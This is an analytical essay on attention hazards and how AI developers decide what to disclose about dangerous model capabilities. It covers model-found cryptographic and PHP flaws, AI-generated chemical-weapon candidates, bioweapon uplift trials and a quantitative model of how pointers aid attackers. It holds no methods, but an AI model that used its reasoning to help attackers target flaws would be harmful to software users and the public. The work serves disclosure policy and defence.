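# Attention hazards: when pointing at a dangerous possibility adds to the danger

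## What an attention hazard is

An attention hazard is the risk that comes from drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even if the possibility is already known and the speaker gives no method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) for one kind of information hazard, his wider category for the harm that true information can do. The idea matters to AI developers because a model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody meant to train, and the developer must then decide whether to disclose them.

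Two developers had to make that choice in late 2026. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics used to encrypt information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026). The companies told the US government and consulted officials about what to make public. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, the companies confirmed that they had made the discoveries. They named no algorithm and refused to publish their methods or the exact dates, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They did disclose that the flaws are in the underlying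 mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

The companies published something close to a bare existence claim, meaning a statement that a capability exists or that someone can achieve it, without the method. Cryptographers still speculated that the finding concerned P-256, an elliptic-curve scheme that web servers widely use to prove their identity, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese article relaying the Wall Street Journal. The companies have not confirmed the guess, and it may be wrong. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, wanted the companies to disclose the findings, but Nick Sullivan, who worked on such systems at Apple and Cloudflare, thought a period of secrecy could give defenders some time.

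### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He excludes falsehoods because many of the ways they hurt people are obvious. A company's false claim to have a code-breaking model, for example, would not count, though it might cause plenty of trouble.

A hazard is also only a risk, so a statement can be hazardous even if it never leads to harm. This makes the label easy to overuse. Convergence Analysis, a research group that published an explainer on the concept, suggests saying "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm and the possibility is merely worth keeping in mind. It advises against applying the label to all biological research. The same caution seems right for AI. Someone who invokes the concept should be able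 to say what the harm would be and who would do it.

Bostrom first sorts these hazards into six modes by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared team may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb, because it can work out the rest. Merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible also makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from drawing more attention to a potent idea or fact, even if people already know it.

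The other three modes come up less often in arguments about AI capabilities. A template hazard arises when people or firms copy an example, such as a bad role model. A signaling hazard arises when the act of communicating reveals something about the sender. An evocation hazard comes from the wording, since a vivid description can trigger states of mind that a dry one would not. One press release can create several of these hazards at once. For example, a company that announces it is withholding a model for safety also signals that it has something worth withholding.

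### Why pointing can help an attacker

Someone who wants to do harm has to find out which of countless methods would work best. That search takes time, money and failed attempts. Anyone who singles out a few especially potent methods does part of the search for the attacker. In Bostrom's biodefense example, if public discussion concentrates on defending against viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising to explore than explosives or chemicals. The more accurately defenders identify their own side's worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions would be to an adversary.

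The argument also explains why "it is already public" does not settle the matter. Publication makes an item available. It does not tell anyone which of the vast number of available items deserves a year's work. Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that further discussion of a public idea can do no further harm, because discussion raises the idea's salience, and he suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one index of how much there is in it. (Clumsy attempts to hide an idea can raise its salience too.)

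The reply that the information is already public still has force in a weaker form. A paper that forty specialists have read and a front-page story are both public, but one more mention draws much more new attention to the paper. The added danger depends on whether the people who could act on the information have already noticed it and taken it seriously. The search argument also assumes that the attacker is short of good ideas. Someone who has the idea but lacks the skill, materials or money gains little from another pointer.

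Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm. He says explicitly that he does not try to determine how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he leaves policy outside the paper's scope. Near the end he writes that in many cases "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may outweigh its harms by so much that people still do too little to gather and spread it, even after counting every hazard. So a person who objects that a statement "would be an attention hazard" has named a way it could do damage, but has not yet given a reason to think that the damage is likely or that silence would be better.

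### Hazards from machine learning research

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, adapted the typology to machine learning. They focused on software that generates or manipulates audio, video, images and text, and used voice cloning as their running example. They kept data hazards and attention hazards, dropped idea hazards as a separate category, and added product hazards, which arise when research produces software that people can use directly for harm.

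They tie each hazard to a different type of attacker. A finished product helps people with minimal technical ability or only a weak motive, such as those who hack for fun. Detailed outputs like code and training data help people who have some technical ability but no high-quality researchers. Attention helps those who may not have realized that a new technology could serve their aims, such as a fraudster who has never considered cloning a voice for a phone scam.

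Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe attention as part of a longer path to harm. First, an attacker has to be aware of the capability and believe that it would help. Deployment comes next, and depends on the attacker's skills, how easily they can reproduce the result, and whether it fits an existing operation. Finally, the attacker has to find it worth the effort to continue. An attention hazard acts mainly on the first step. It can bring the capability to an attacker's notice, and it can supply evidence that persuades whoever controls the money. A scammer who sees how voice cloning could be useful may still have to convince a superior that it works well enough to justify the cost, and a statement from an authoritative third party can help. By this reasoning, an announcement from a leading AI company is more hazardous than the same sentence from an anonymous forum user, because the company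 is in a position to know.

Their most useful point for anyone deciding whether to speak is that the remedies for different hazards can conflict. Limiting an attention hazard means being careful about telling journalists, and others with a large reach, how criminals might use voice cloning. But public concern may be needed to make technology platforms invest in detecting cloned voices, or to make telephone companies build systems that make it harder to fake a caller's number. The US government faced the same conflict over the December 2026 cryptography notices. It wanted companies and agencies to move to newer encryption at once, but it could hardly give them an urgent reason without also telling eavesdroppers that some of the old encryption had a flaw.

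### Sorting what a developer might say

In practice the categories overlap, because readers of the same sentence know different things. A claim that a capability exists is an idea hazard for readers who had never thought of it, and an attention hazard for those who had heard of it but ignored it.

A case from 2022 involves both kinds of reader. A Swiss government laboratory invited Sean Ekins's small drug-discovery company to speak about how AI for designing drugs might be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," Ekins and three co-authors admitted in their paper on the case, the first page of which appears in his later slide talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The researchers switched their software from avoiding toxicity to seeking it, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX and other known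 chemical weapons. They made none of them, and Fabio Urbina, the paper's lead author, told The Verge that synthesis would be a further barrier for anyone who tried.

The invitation had given experts in the field an idea that was new to them. Yet the team had trained on a public database and built on software similar to what anyone could download. The paper could therefore give the same idea to a reader who knew those tools well but had never connected them with weapons. Urbina recalled that the team went "back and forth" about publishing because they did not want to give bad actors the idea. They decided to publish because they reasoned that some adversary was probably thinking about it already, or soon would be.

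The authors held back details to deal with the data hazard, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Nobody controlled the attention very well. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins recalled that the journal accidentally released the article early, during a war, and he thought it would probably have drawn less notice at another time. People emailed to ask for the molecules, which he wrote the company would never share. He does not say who asked, and curiosity would explain the requests as well as malice would.

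A more recent capability shows the range of options a developer has. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave a technical account the same day. The table lists five things a developer could say or do about such a capability, with Anthropic's choice on each.

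| Statement or act | Main hazard | Anthropic's choice in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model can find and exploit unknown flaws in major software." | Idea hazard or attention hazard, depending on the reader | Announced it |
| "Look for this class of flaw, in this kind of program." | Attention hazard | Explained why its testers concentrated on memory-safety bugs |
| "Here is how we set the model to work." | Idea hazard, shading into data hazard as the detail grows | Described the set-up in outline |
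| "Here is an unrepaired flaw, with code that exploits it." | Data hazard | Withheld the details |
| Releasing the model to everyone | Product hazard | Gave access only to selected organizations |

Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired when the technical account appeared, so Carlini and colleagues discussed many of them in general terms, which they conceded made some of their claims hard to verify. For some flaws they published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document that reveals nothing about its contents but lets the company prove later that it had the document at the time. They promised to publish each document once the disclosure process for that flaw had ended.

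Danger can rise unevenly down the table. In the drug-design case, public tools already covered most of the later rows, and the existence claim supplied much of what was missing. Attackers who read the Mythos Preview announcement could not get that model, but they could get older ones. Carlini and colleagues urged defenders to start using those immediately, and reported that Claude Opus 4.6, already on general release, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. That was good advice for defenders, but attackers could also learn from it that a model available to them could find serious flaws.

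### Misuse and racing

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect, which distinguishes two worries about capability announcements. An enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy, or a potential one, obtains information that makes it stronger and so more of a threat. This includes misuse by criminals or hostile states. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor grows stronger and weakens one's own position, even though the competitor means no harm.

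The second comes close to the fear that announcements make rival AI developers hurry, but Bostrom defines a competitiveness hazard as a loss to the firm that gave the information away. When rivals rush and take less care, the loss falls on everybody, including people with no stake in any of the firms. His discussion of military research is closer to that case. He argues that if a leading country cannot keep its weapons secret for more than about one generation, inventing new generations faster may not lengthen its lead and may only speed both sides toward more destructive weapons.

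A warning about misuse can contain an argument for developing AI faster. The announcement of Anthropic's Project Glasswing called the new cyber capabilities another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Attackers and rivals also look for different things in the same text. In the cryptography case, naming the weak algorithm would mostly have helped attackers. The two companies instead published the news that their unreleased models had independently found such flaws. This is of little use to an attacker, but every other laboratory can learn from it what its own next model might be able to do.

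## Estimating how much danger a statement adds

Whether an attention hazard justifies silence depends on the statement's counterfactual effect, which is how much it changes what would have happened without it. Estimating this effect mostly involves answering four questions.

1. Who will hear this who did not already know it?
2. Would they have found it soon anyway?
3. Is finding the avenue their main obstacle, or is it skill, materials or computing power?
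4. What do defenders gain from the same words?

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) recommends making a similar estimate when deciding how much access to AI models to allow. The estimate should cover the "net marginal uplift" to both malicious and benevolent users, meaning the ability they gain beyond what they already had. Kembery concedes that even rough estimates would take considerable work. A developer with a week to decide will mostly be guessing, but critics can challenge four separate guesses more easily than one overall feeling that a topic is dangerous.

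### A model of the attacker's search

Bostrom's argument about the attacker's search has no numbers, but adding some, even invented ones, shows when the argument is strong and when it is weak.

Suppose an attacker could pursue any of 200 avenues, of which only 2 work, and has the time and money to examine 10 of them, picked at random. The attacker fails if both working avenues are among the 190 left unexamined. The chance of that is

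190/200 × 189/199 ≈ 0.902

so the chance of finding at least one working avenue is 1 − 0.902, or about 9.8%.

Now someone publishes a warning that lists 20 especially worrying avenues, including both of the ones that work. The attacker still examines only 10, but takes them from the list. The chance of missing both falls to

10/20 × 9/19 ≈ 0.237

and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 76%.

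The attacker still has to carry out the attack. If they have a 1% chance of succeeding at that, the warning raises the overall chance of a successful attack from about 0.1% to 0.8%, an increase of roughly 0.7 percentage points. If they have a 50% chance, the overall chance rises from about 5% to 38%, an increase of 33 points. Even a skilled attacker gains nothing from the warning if they already had the list.

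The table varies the example. Its last two columns give the added chance of a successful attack, in percentage points.

| Situation | Chance of finding an avenue without the statement | Chance with it | Added danger if 1% can carry it out | Added danger if 50% can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 9.8% | 76% | 0.7 | 33 |
| The attacker already had the list | 76% | 76% | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker can examine 100 avenues | 75% | 100% | 0.25 | 12 |
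| 20 of the 200 avenues work, and the list names them all | 66% | 100% | 0.3 | 17 |
| No list, but the statement persuades the attacker to examine 20 avenues instead of 10 | 9.8% | 19% | 0.1 | 5 |

The last row is the closest to a bare existence claim. Such a claim does not narrow down the avenues an attacker has to search, but it may convince them to search harder. In this example, that adds about a seventh as much danger as the list does. The exact ratio depends on the invented numbers, but encouraging an attacker to search usually helps them less than telling them where to look.

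The row with 20 working avenues matters because attackers often have more than one way in. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites, repaired two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Four weeks later they patched another seven critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Where flaws are that common, pointing to one of them saves an attacker less work.

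The added danger also depends on the size of the audience. If 100 equally weak attackers read the warning, an increase of only 0.7 percentage points in each one's chance of success raises the expected number of successful attacks from about 0.1 to nearly 0.8. A warning on a front page can therefore add more danger than the same warning in a specialist newsletter.

Real attackers do not pick at random. Experienced ones start with whatever looks promising, so their chance of success without the list is higher than in the model, and the list helps them less. The estimate also depends on the list being accurate. If neither working avenue were on it, the warning would waste the attacker's time.

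### When AI makes both search and skill cheaper

PHP2Shell also shows that the answer to the question about obstacles can change within two years. In 2024 five auditors from the security firm Quarkslab spent 57 days examining PHP's core. One of them, Mihail Kirov, described the work in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. The auditors found a way to crash the engine reliably and suspected that the defect allowed more than a crash, but had limited time and reported it as a crash. In 2026 three teams turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks.

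Kirov later measured how close the auditors had come. Turning their crash into the serious version required a three-character change to their test input, 923 characters of filler and a different server set-up. PHP's developers had also seen signs of the deeper problem in 2024. They thought an attack was possible in theory but found no concrete way to carry one out, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

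In 2024, a public hint to look at how PHP handles running out of memory would have left most attackers with the hard part, which specialists already looking there had not managed. By the summer of 2026, the same hint would have been much more useful to anyone with a strong model. Kirov's explanation is that the code had stayed the same but examining it took fewer resources. Kirov's employer sells automated security testing and benefits from this explanation, but the Foundation's chronology is consistent with it.

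Cheaper AI therefore changes two numbers in the model. Attackers can search more avenues without help, which makes a pointer less valuable to them, but they also become more likely to complete an attack, which makes it more valuable. For an attacker who can examine 100 avenues and has a 50% chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of success is about 38% if everyone stays silent and 50% if someone publishes the list. The warning adds 12 percentage points, far more than the 0.7 it added for the weak attacker. Yet about three quarters of the danger would exist even if everyone stayed silent.

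### Danger that arrives early

If other people would find the dangerous possibility within a year anyway, a statement about it brings the danger forward by at most a year rather than creating it. How much that matters depends on what would have happened in that time.

If a public statement leads attackers to a flaw a year early and no repair is possible, they get one extra year of use. That may be serious, but it is less than the total harm the flaw will ever do. Now suppose that maintainers already know about the flaw and will repair it in three months. Without the statement, attackers would find it after twelve months, when it has already been repaired. If the statement leads them to it after one month, before the repair, users face two months of attacks that would otherwise never have happened.

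Short delays can therefore be valuable. Kembery argues that even a few hours or days of head start can allow patches to be deployed in time to prevent serious harm. In July 2026, the security company Searchlight Cyber published an advisory about a flaw in WordPress, a widely used website system, on the same day the patch came out. It also released a public tool for checking whether a site was affected, but held back the full technical details so that defenders could update before attackers worked out the flaw from the patch.

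Developers should be careful with the claim that somebody else would have said it anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publication helps attackers more than defenders. It counts the chance that attackers would discover the knowledge independently, but sets aside the excuse that another researcher would publish it. That seems right for a rule meant to guide a whole field, because if every researcher relied on the excuse, it would justify every publication. A single developer estimating the effect of one announcement has to consider what rivals are about to announce, but it should have evidence about them, since it is convenient to assume they would say the same thing.

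### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publishing research, which usually contains far more than an existence claim. Their factors still work for a single sentence.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have had the knowledge without it (counterfactual possession), whether they can absorb and apply it, and whether the knowledge is sufficient on its own. Together these factors produce what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The most capable attackers may already have the knowledge and the least capable cannot use it, so publication mainly helps those in between.

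A bare claim that something is possible is easy to understand but hard to act on. For example, the sentence "AI can find serious flaws in widely used software" is hardly news to any competent attacker by December 2026. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview could do this. In May, Google's researchers found a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw and thought the exploit had probably been built with AI, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). A reader of the sentence would still need a model, a target and the skill to carry out an attack. The sentence most helps attackers who have the tools but have doubted that searching for flaws would be worth the effort.

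For defenders, the factors are how many more people and how much more money publication would bring to the search for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. A bare claim can help a lot in attracting people and money. For example, a security manager who has asked for more staff can show it to whoever sets the budget. It does little for the other two factors, because defenders can't write a patch without knowing what the flaw is.

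Some remedies, however, do not depend on the details. After the cryptography announcements of December 2026, for example, organizations could start moving to post-quantum encryption without knowing which older scheme was weak. A vague warning is therefore most useful when a general remedy already exists but people have been slow to adopt it. When the only remedy is a specific repair, the people who can make it need to hear first.

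Shevlane and Dafoe also warned against applying conclusions from computer security to AI research. Disclosing a software flaw often favors defenders, because the maintainers can usually fix it and send users the fix. There may be no equivalent fix for a new way of using AI to deceive people. A developer whose model finds software flaws faces both kinds of problem, because maintainers can patch each flaw but no patch removes the ability to find more.

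Repairs can be hard even in software. The PHP developers considered several approaches to the memory problem, and each one risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to knock servers offline, or forcing changes on many outside programmers. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the final repair touched about 200 files and needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. Before assuming that a warning will help defenders, a developer should ask the maintainers how long a repair would take.

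### The four questions on one case

Suppose a developer's unreleased model has found serious flaws in several popular file-transfer programs, which companies use to send each other confidential documents. The programs' maintainers do not know about the flaws yet. The developer is considering a public statement: "Our new model can find serious flaws in widely used file-transfer software."

**Who will hear this who did not already know it?** Most of the audience will never attack anything. Criminal groups that already attack file-transfer programs would learn only that there is more to find. The concern is capable groups working on other targets, which might switch. The developer should therefore try to estimate how many of these groups there are, and the number may be quite small.

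**Would others have found it soon anyway?** PHP2Shell is the closest real parallel. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif and a team at OpenAI independently reported the same underlying defect. The security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on August 24. These reports look like strong evidence that a flaw one good model can find will not stay hidden for long.

But the finders had more in common than "independently" suggests. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI program and, by Pearlman's account, was working with an OpenAI model. Some of the coincidence may come from well-equipped people examining the same target with similar tools. Criminals with weaker models could take much longer. On the other hand, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, three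 days before word of them began to circulate publicly. Somebody may have found the flaws independently, or word of them may have leaked earlier than anyone noticed. For the file-transfer flaws, some months seems a more reasonable guess than a few days or several years.

**Is finding the avenue their main obstacle?** That depends on their tools. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), the companies that found the flaws tried to keep them quiet until patches were ready because current cybersecurity models can quickly turn a newly discovered flaw into a working exploit. For a group with such a model, knowing where to look may be most of what is missing. A group without one still has to do the kind of work that specialists failed at in 2024.

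Defenders gain little from the same words at this stage. A company that uses file-transfer software could take it off the public internet or make sure that somebody is available to install patches, but it could not repair anything. The maintainers would know that something was wrong but not what, and they might spend weeks looking in the wrong place.

Together, these answers suggest that the bare statement carries a modest risk and, before the maintainers know more, a modest benefit. In the search model, persuading a capable group to look twice as hard raises its chance of success by about 5 percentage points, while giving it a list of likely places raises it by 33. If the developer also named the program and the component at fault, the added risk would move toward the higher figure, and customers would still have no patch to install. The maintainers need those details, so the estimate depends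 heavily on who receives the statement. It also changes over time, because once a patch is out, the same public details help customers decide how urgently to install it.

The least reliable guess in this estimate is how many capable groups would change targets because of an announcement. The record of past warnings is the best available check on that guess.

### Common mistakes

The danger a statement adds depends on how many of the people it reaches want to attack, could do so and did not already know of the possibility, so it is a mistake to treat every listener as an attacker. A front-page story may have millions of readers, but a thousandfold increase in readers could add only two such people, or none. A small audience can be more dangerous than a large one if it includes more of them. For example, a post on a forum for people who sell stolen data may have few readers, but a large share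 of them may meet all three conditions.

People also count total harm when they should count added harm. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers used PHP2Shell to compromise 24 firewalls, and that one breach reached a network linked to the US government. The leak of October 20, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, added only part of this harm. The maintainers had planned to publish their patches on October 22, and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs. The leak led the maintainers to publish on October 21 instead. The harm it added is the difference between what happened and what would have followed the planned release, when more defenders might have been ready. That difference could still be substantial.

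The same comparison can count against a speaker. A developer cannot excuse announcing a flaw on the grounds that software has thousands of others, just as a critic cannot blame the announcement for every later attack.

Ignoring defenders is probably the easiest mistake to make, because an attacker with a new idea is more vivid than an administrator who installs an update a week early. The 2024 audit of PHP shows how this mistake can hide the harm of withholding information. The published report replaced each of the two sensitive findings with a single line promising details after the repairs. The more serious finding received a catalogue number, but the entry stayed unpublished for two years. Kirov wrote that during that time hosting providers and corporate security teams had nothing they could act on or even ask about.

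Publishing the details in 2024 might not have been better, since no fix was ready and nobody knew of a working attack. But the fix stalled partly because PHP's security team could not agree on an approach and had too few people, which The PHP Foundation called a "structural failure". A public statement that PHP had a serious unfixed memory problem, with no technical detail, might have attracted money and engineers. It might also have attracted attackers, though in 2024 they would have had to do most of the work by hand.

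## Whether public warnings have taught attackers

The example people most often cite against public warnings comes from al-Qaeda. On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, about biological and chemical weapons. He said that despite their danger, al-Qaeda noticed these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

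The message came to light by luck, when Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul after the US-led invasion of 2001. The seller claimed they had been stolen from Atif's office. Attackers seldom write down why they chose a weapon, and nobody has comparable messages from groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing.

### What al-Qaeda did with the idea

In an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reconstructed what followed. Atif and al-Zawahiri began a program in May 1999, called it "Yogurt", and gave it a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri had already concluded that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed.

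The first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who traveled to Europe to look for vaccines and a dangerous strain of anthrax. He obtained neither and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree. Sufaat worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached refused to help. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

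So attention started an effort, if al-Zawahiri's explanation is right, but it did not supply the ability to finish. Both parts need some qualification.

Al-Qaeda was interested in weapons of mass destruction before 1999. The formal structure it adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for them, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a "religious duty" in 1998. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the interest to the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. The warnings therefore can't have given al-Qaeda the general idea, and at most they steered its existing ambition toward biological weapons.

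That effect is still serious, and it may have taken very little to produce. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Cohen did not explain how to carry out such an attack. Al-Zawahiri looked for technical reading himself, and the book he was studying led him to articles in ordinary scientific journals.

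The case also doesn't prove that attention is harmless when attackers lack the ability to act on it. Al-Qaeda had failed for more than two years to get what it needed, but an invasion then stopped the work, and nobody knows what a better-funded third specialist would have achieved. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the program had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had believed.

The claim that caught al-Zawahiri's interest was also partly false, since such weapons were not simple for al-Qaeda to make. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes falsehoods, but here the exaggeration seems to have caused much of the harm, because a reader with a tiny budget has more reason to try something supposedly easy. A speaker could have warned about the same danger without calling the weapons simple to make.

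### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that policymakers overrate the danger of published information and materials. She reasoned that biological work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice, usually alongside someone who already has them, and struggle to put in writing. A weapons program also has to combine many people's skills over years, which takes stable management and open communication. Secrecy hinders both, so a group hiding from the police would find it hard to learn.

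Aum Shinrikyo fits this account well. The cult had money, technology and, as a religious organization, legal protections that limited state interference. Yet it acquired only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, which it released over Tokyo in 1993. Pita and Gunaratna add that even the American and Soviet programs, with large teams of specialists, had to abandon some lines of research.

If skill is the barrier, a warning mostly recruits people who will fail, but how much skill is needed depends on the tools of the time. Ready-made kits and commercial services now do work that once took years of practice, and a language model can answer a beginner's questions at any hour. A failure from 1993 or 2001 may therefore be a poor guide to how somebody starting today would do. A front-page warning also reaches many people, and the best of a thousand beginners may succeed where the average one would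 fail.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this directly in a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

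Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the others. They also got further into the work, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

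Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial was better at ruling out a huge effect than at detecting a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the study would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. They overestimated beginners in general and, on this evidence, how much a model would help.

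The details give some support to both sides of the argument about skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if much of the work is easier to show than to describe. But growing cells was supposed to be hard for this reason, since people normally learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. Other steps were much harder than the planners expected. Tacit knowledge seems to be a much bigger obstacle in some steps than in others, and in some it is a small one.

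The trial also gave its participants three things that al-Qaeda never had: a fully equipped laboratory, materials in stock, and work that the researchers had already divided into separate tasks. Abdur Rauf Ahmed reportedly failed to get the strain and the money. Even perfect explanations of laboratory technique from a model would not have solved either problem, so the trial does not show whether AI would help a group overcome the problems that stopped al-Qaeda.

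The results for computer-based work look very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Experts using only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with models beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners probably could have gotten more help from the models than they did.

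The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is the best available measure of how much the need for hands-on work still protected people in 2025. The gap could be closing. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They expect beginners to get better at using models, and they note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer of the errors that held their participants back.

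In the search model, the danger a pointer adds is proportional to the attacker's chance of carrying out the attack. So if a warning was safe to give in 1997 because almost nobody could act on it, its danger needs to be estimated again each time the tools improve.

### When the audience can already act

Cases where skill was never the obstacle help show what attention does by itself. The most thorough research on such cases is about news coverage of suicide. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun, Pirkis and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies. Suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the coverage named the method, deaths by the same method rose by about 30%. General reporting on suicide showed no clear association with the number of deaths.

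These studies come closer than most to separating the effect of attention from the effect of details, because the audience already knew that suicide was possible. The second figure suggests that making a known option more noticeable can change which option people choose. The size of the effect can also depend on the kind of story, since stories about suicide in general did not have the effect that stories about celebrity suicides did.

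Attention is probably not the only cause, however. Someone who admired the celebrity may identify with them or be grieving, which is closer to what Bostrom calls a template hazard, where people copy an example. The studies are also observational, so other events in the same weeks could account for part of the rise. The 13% and 30% figures concern people in a personal crisis, who need no team, budget or training to act, so it would be wrong to apply them to terrorists or hackers. The studies do support Bostrom's more general point that discussing something everybody already knows can still do harm.

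Software provides a record of deliberate attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws not yet publicly known. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Attention explains only part of that enormous increase. A disclosure usually came with a technical description, and often with a patch that revealed more. Attackers who had been using a flaw sparingly to keep it secret also lost their reason to hold back. Bilge and Dumitraş could study only flaws that somebody was already exploiting, so the increase would be smaller for an ordinary flaw, which may never interest an attacker. The study is also 14 years old and dates from a time when turning a description into a working attack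 took an expert's labor.

The 312 days matter as much as the increase in attacks. While the flaw was not public, users were protected from the many attackers who did not know about it but exposed to the few who did. Whether disclosure did more good than harm depended on how quickly users installed the fix, which a count of attacks does not measure.

### One hint and one leak

The PHP flaws of October 2026 allow a closer look because people outside the small group that first knew of them found out in stages. The first stage did little more than draw attention to the flaws.

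*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) relays the account of Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software. By his account, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday, October 16, that something was coming in PHP. The company had no further details. That night it found the same problem using its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details the next day, and some of its findings matched them.

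Chainguard could have run that search on any night, but the hint gave it a reason to run it then and to believe there was something to find. The name of a program and a credible source were enough for a team with the right tools.

Lorenc had a reason to stress how easy the discovery was. Chainguard, his company, later released repaired software before the agreed time, which angered PHP's maintainers, and he defended the early release partly by citing how little effort the discovery had taken. Chainguard is also a security company with its own search tools and a leading model, so the episode doesn't show what an attacker with a weaker model could have done with the same hint. Still, it is a much more direct demonstration than al-Zawahiri's message, because the discovery came within one night of the hint, while al-Qaeda spent more than two years without succeeding.

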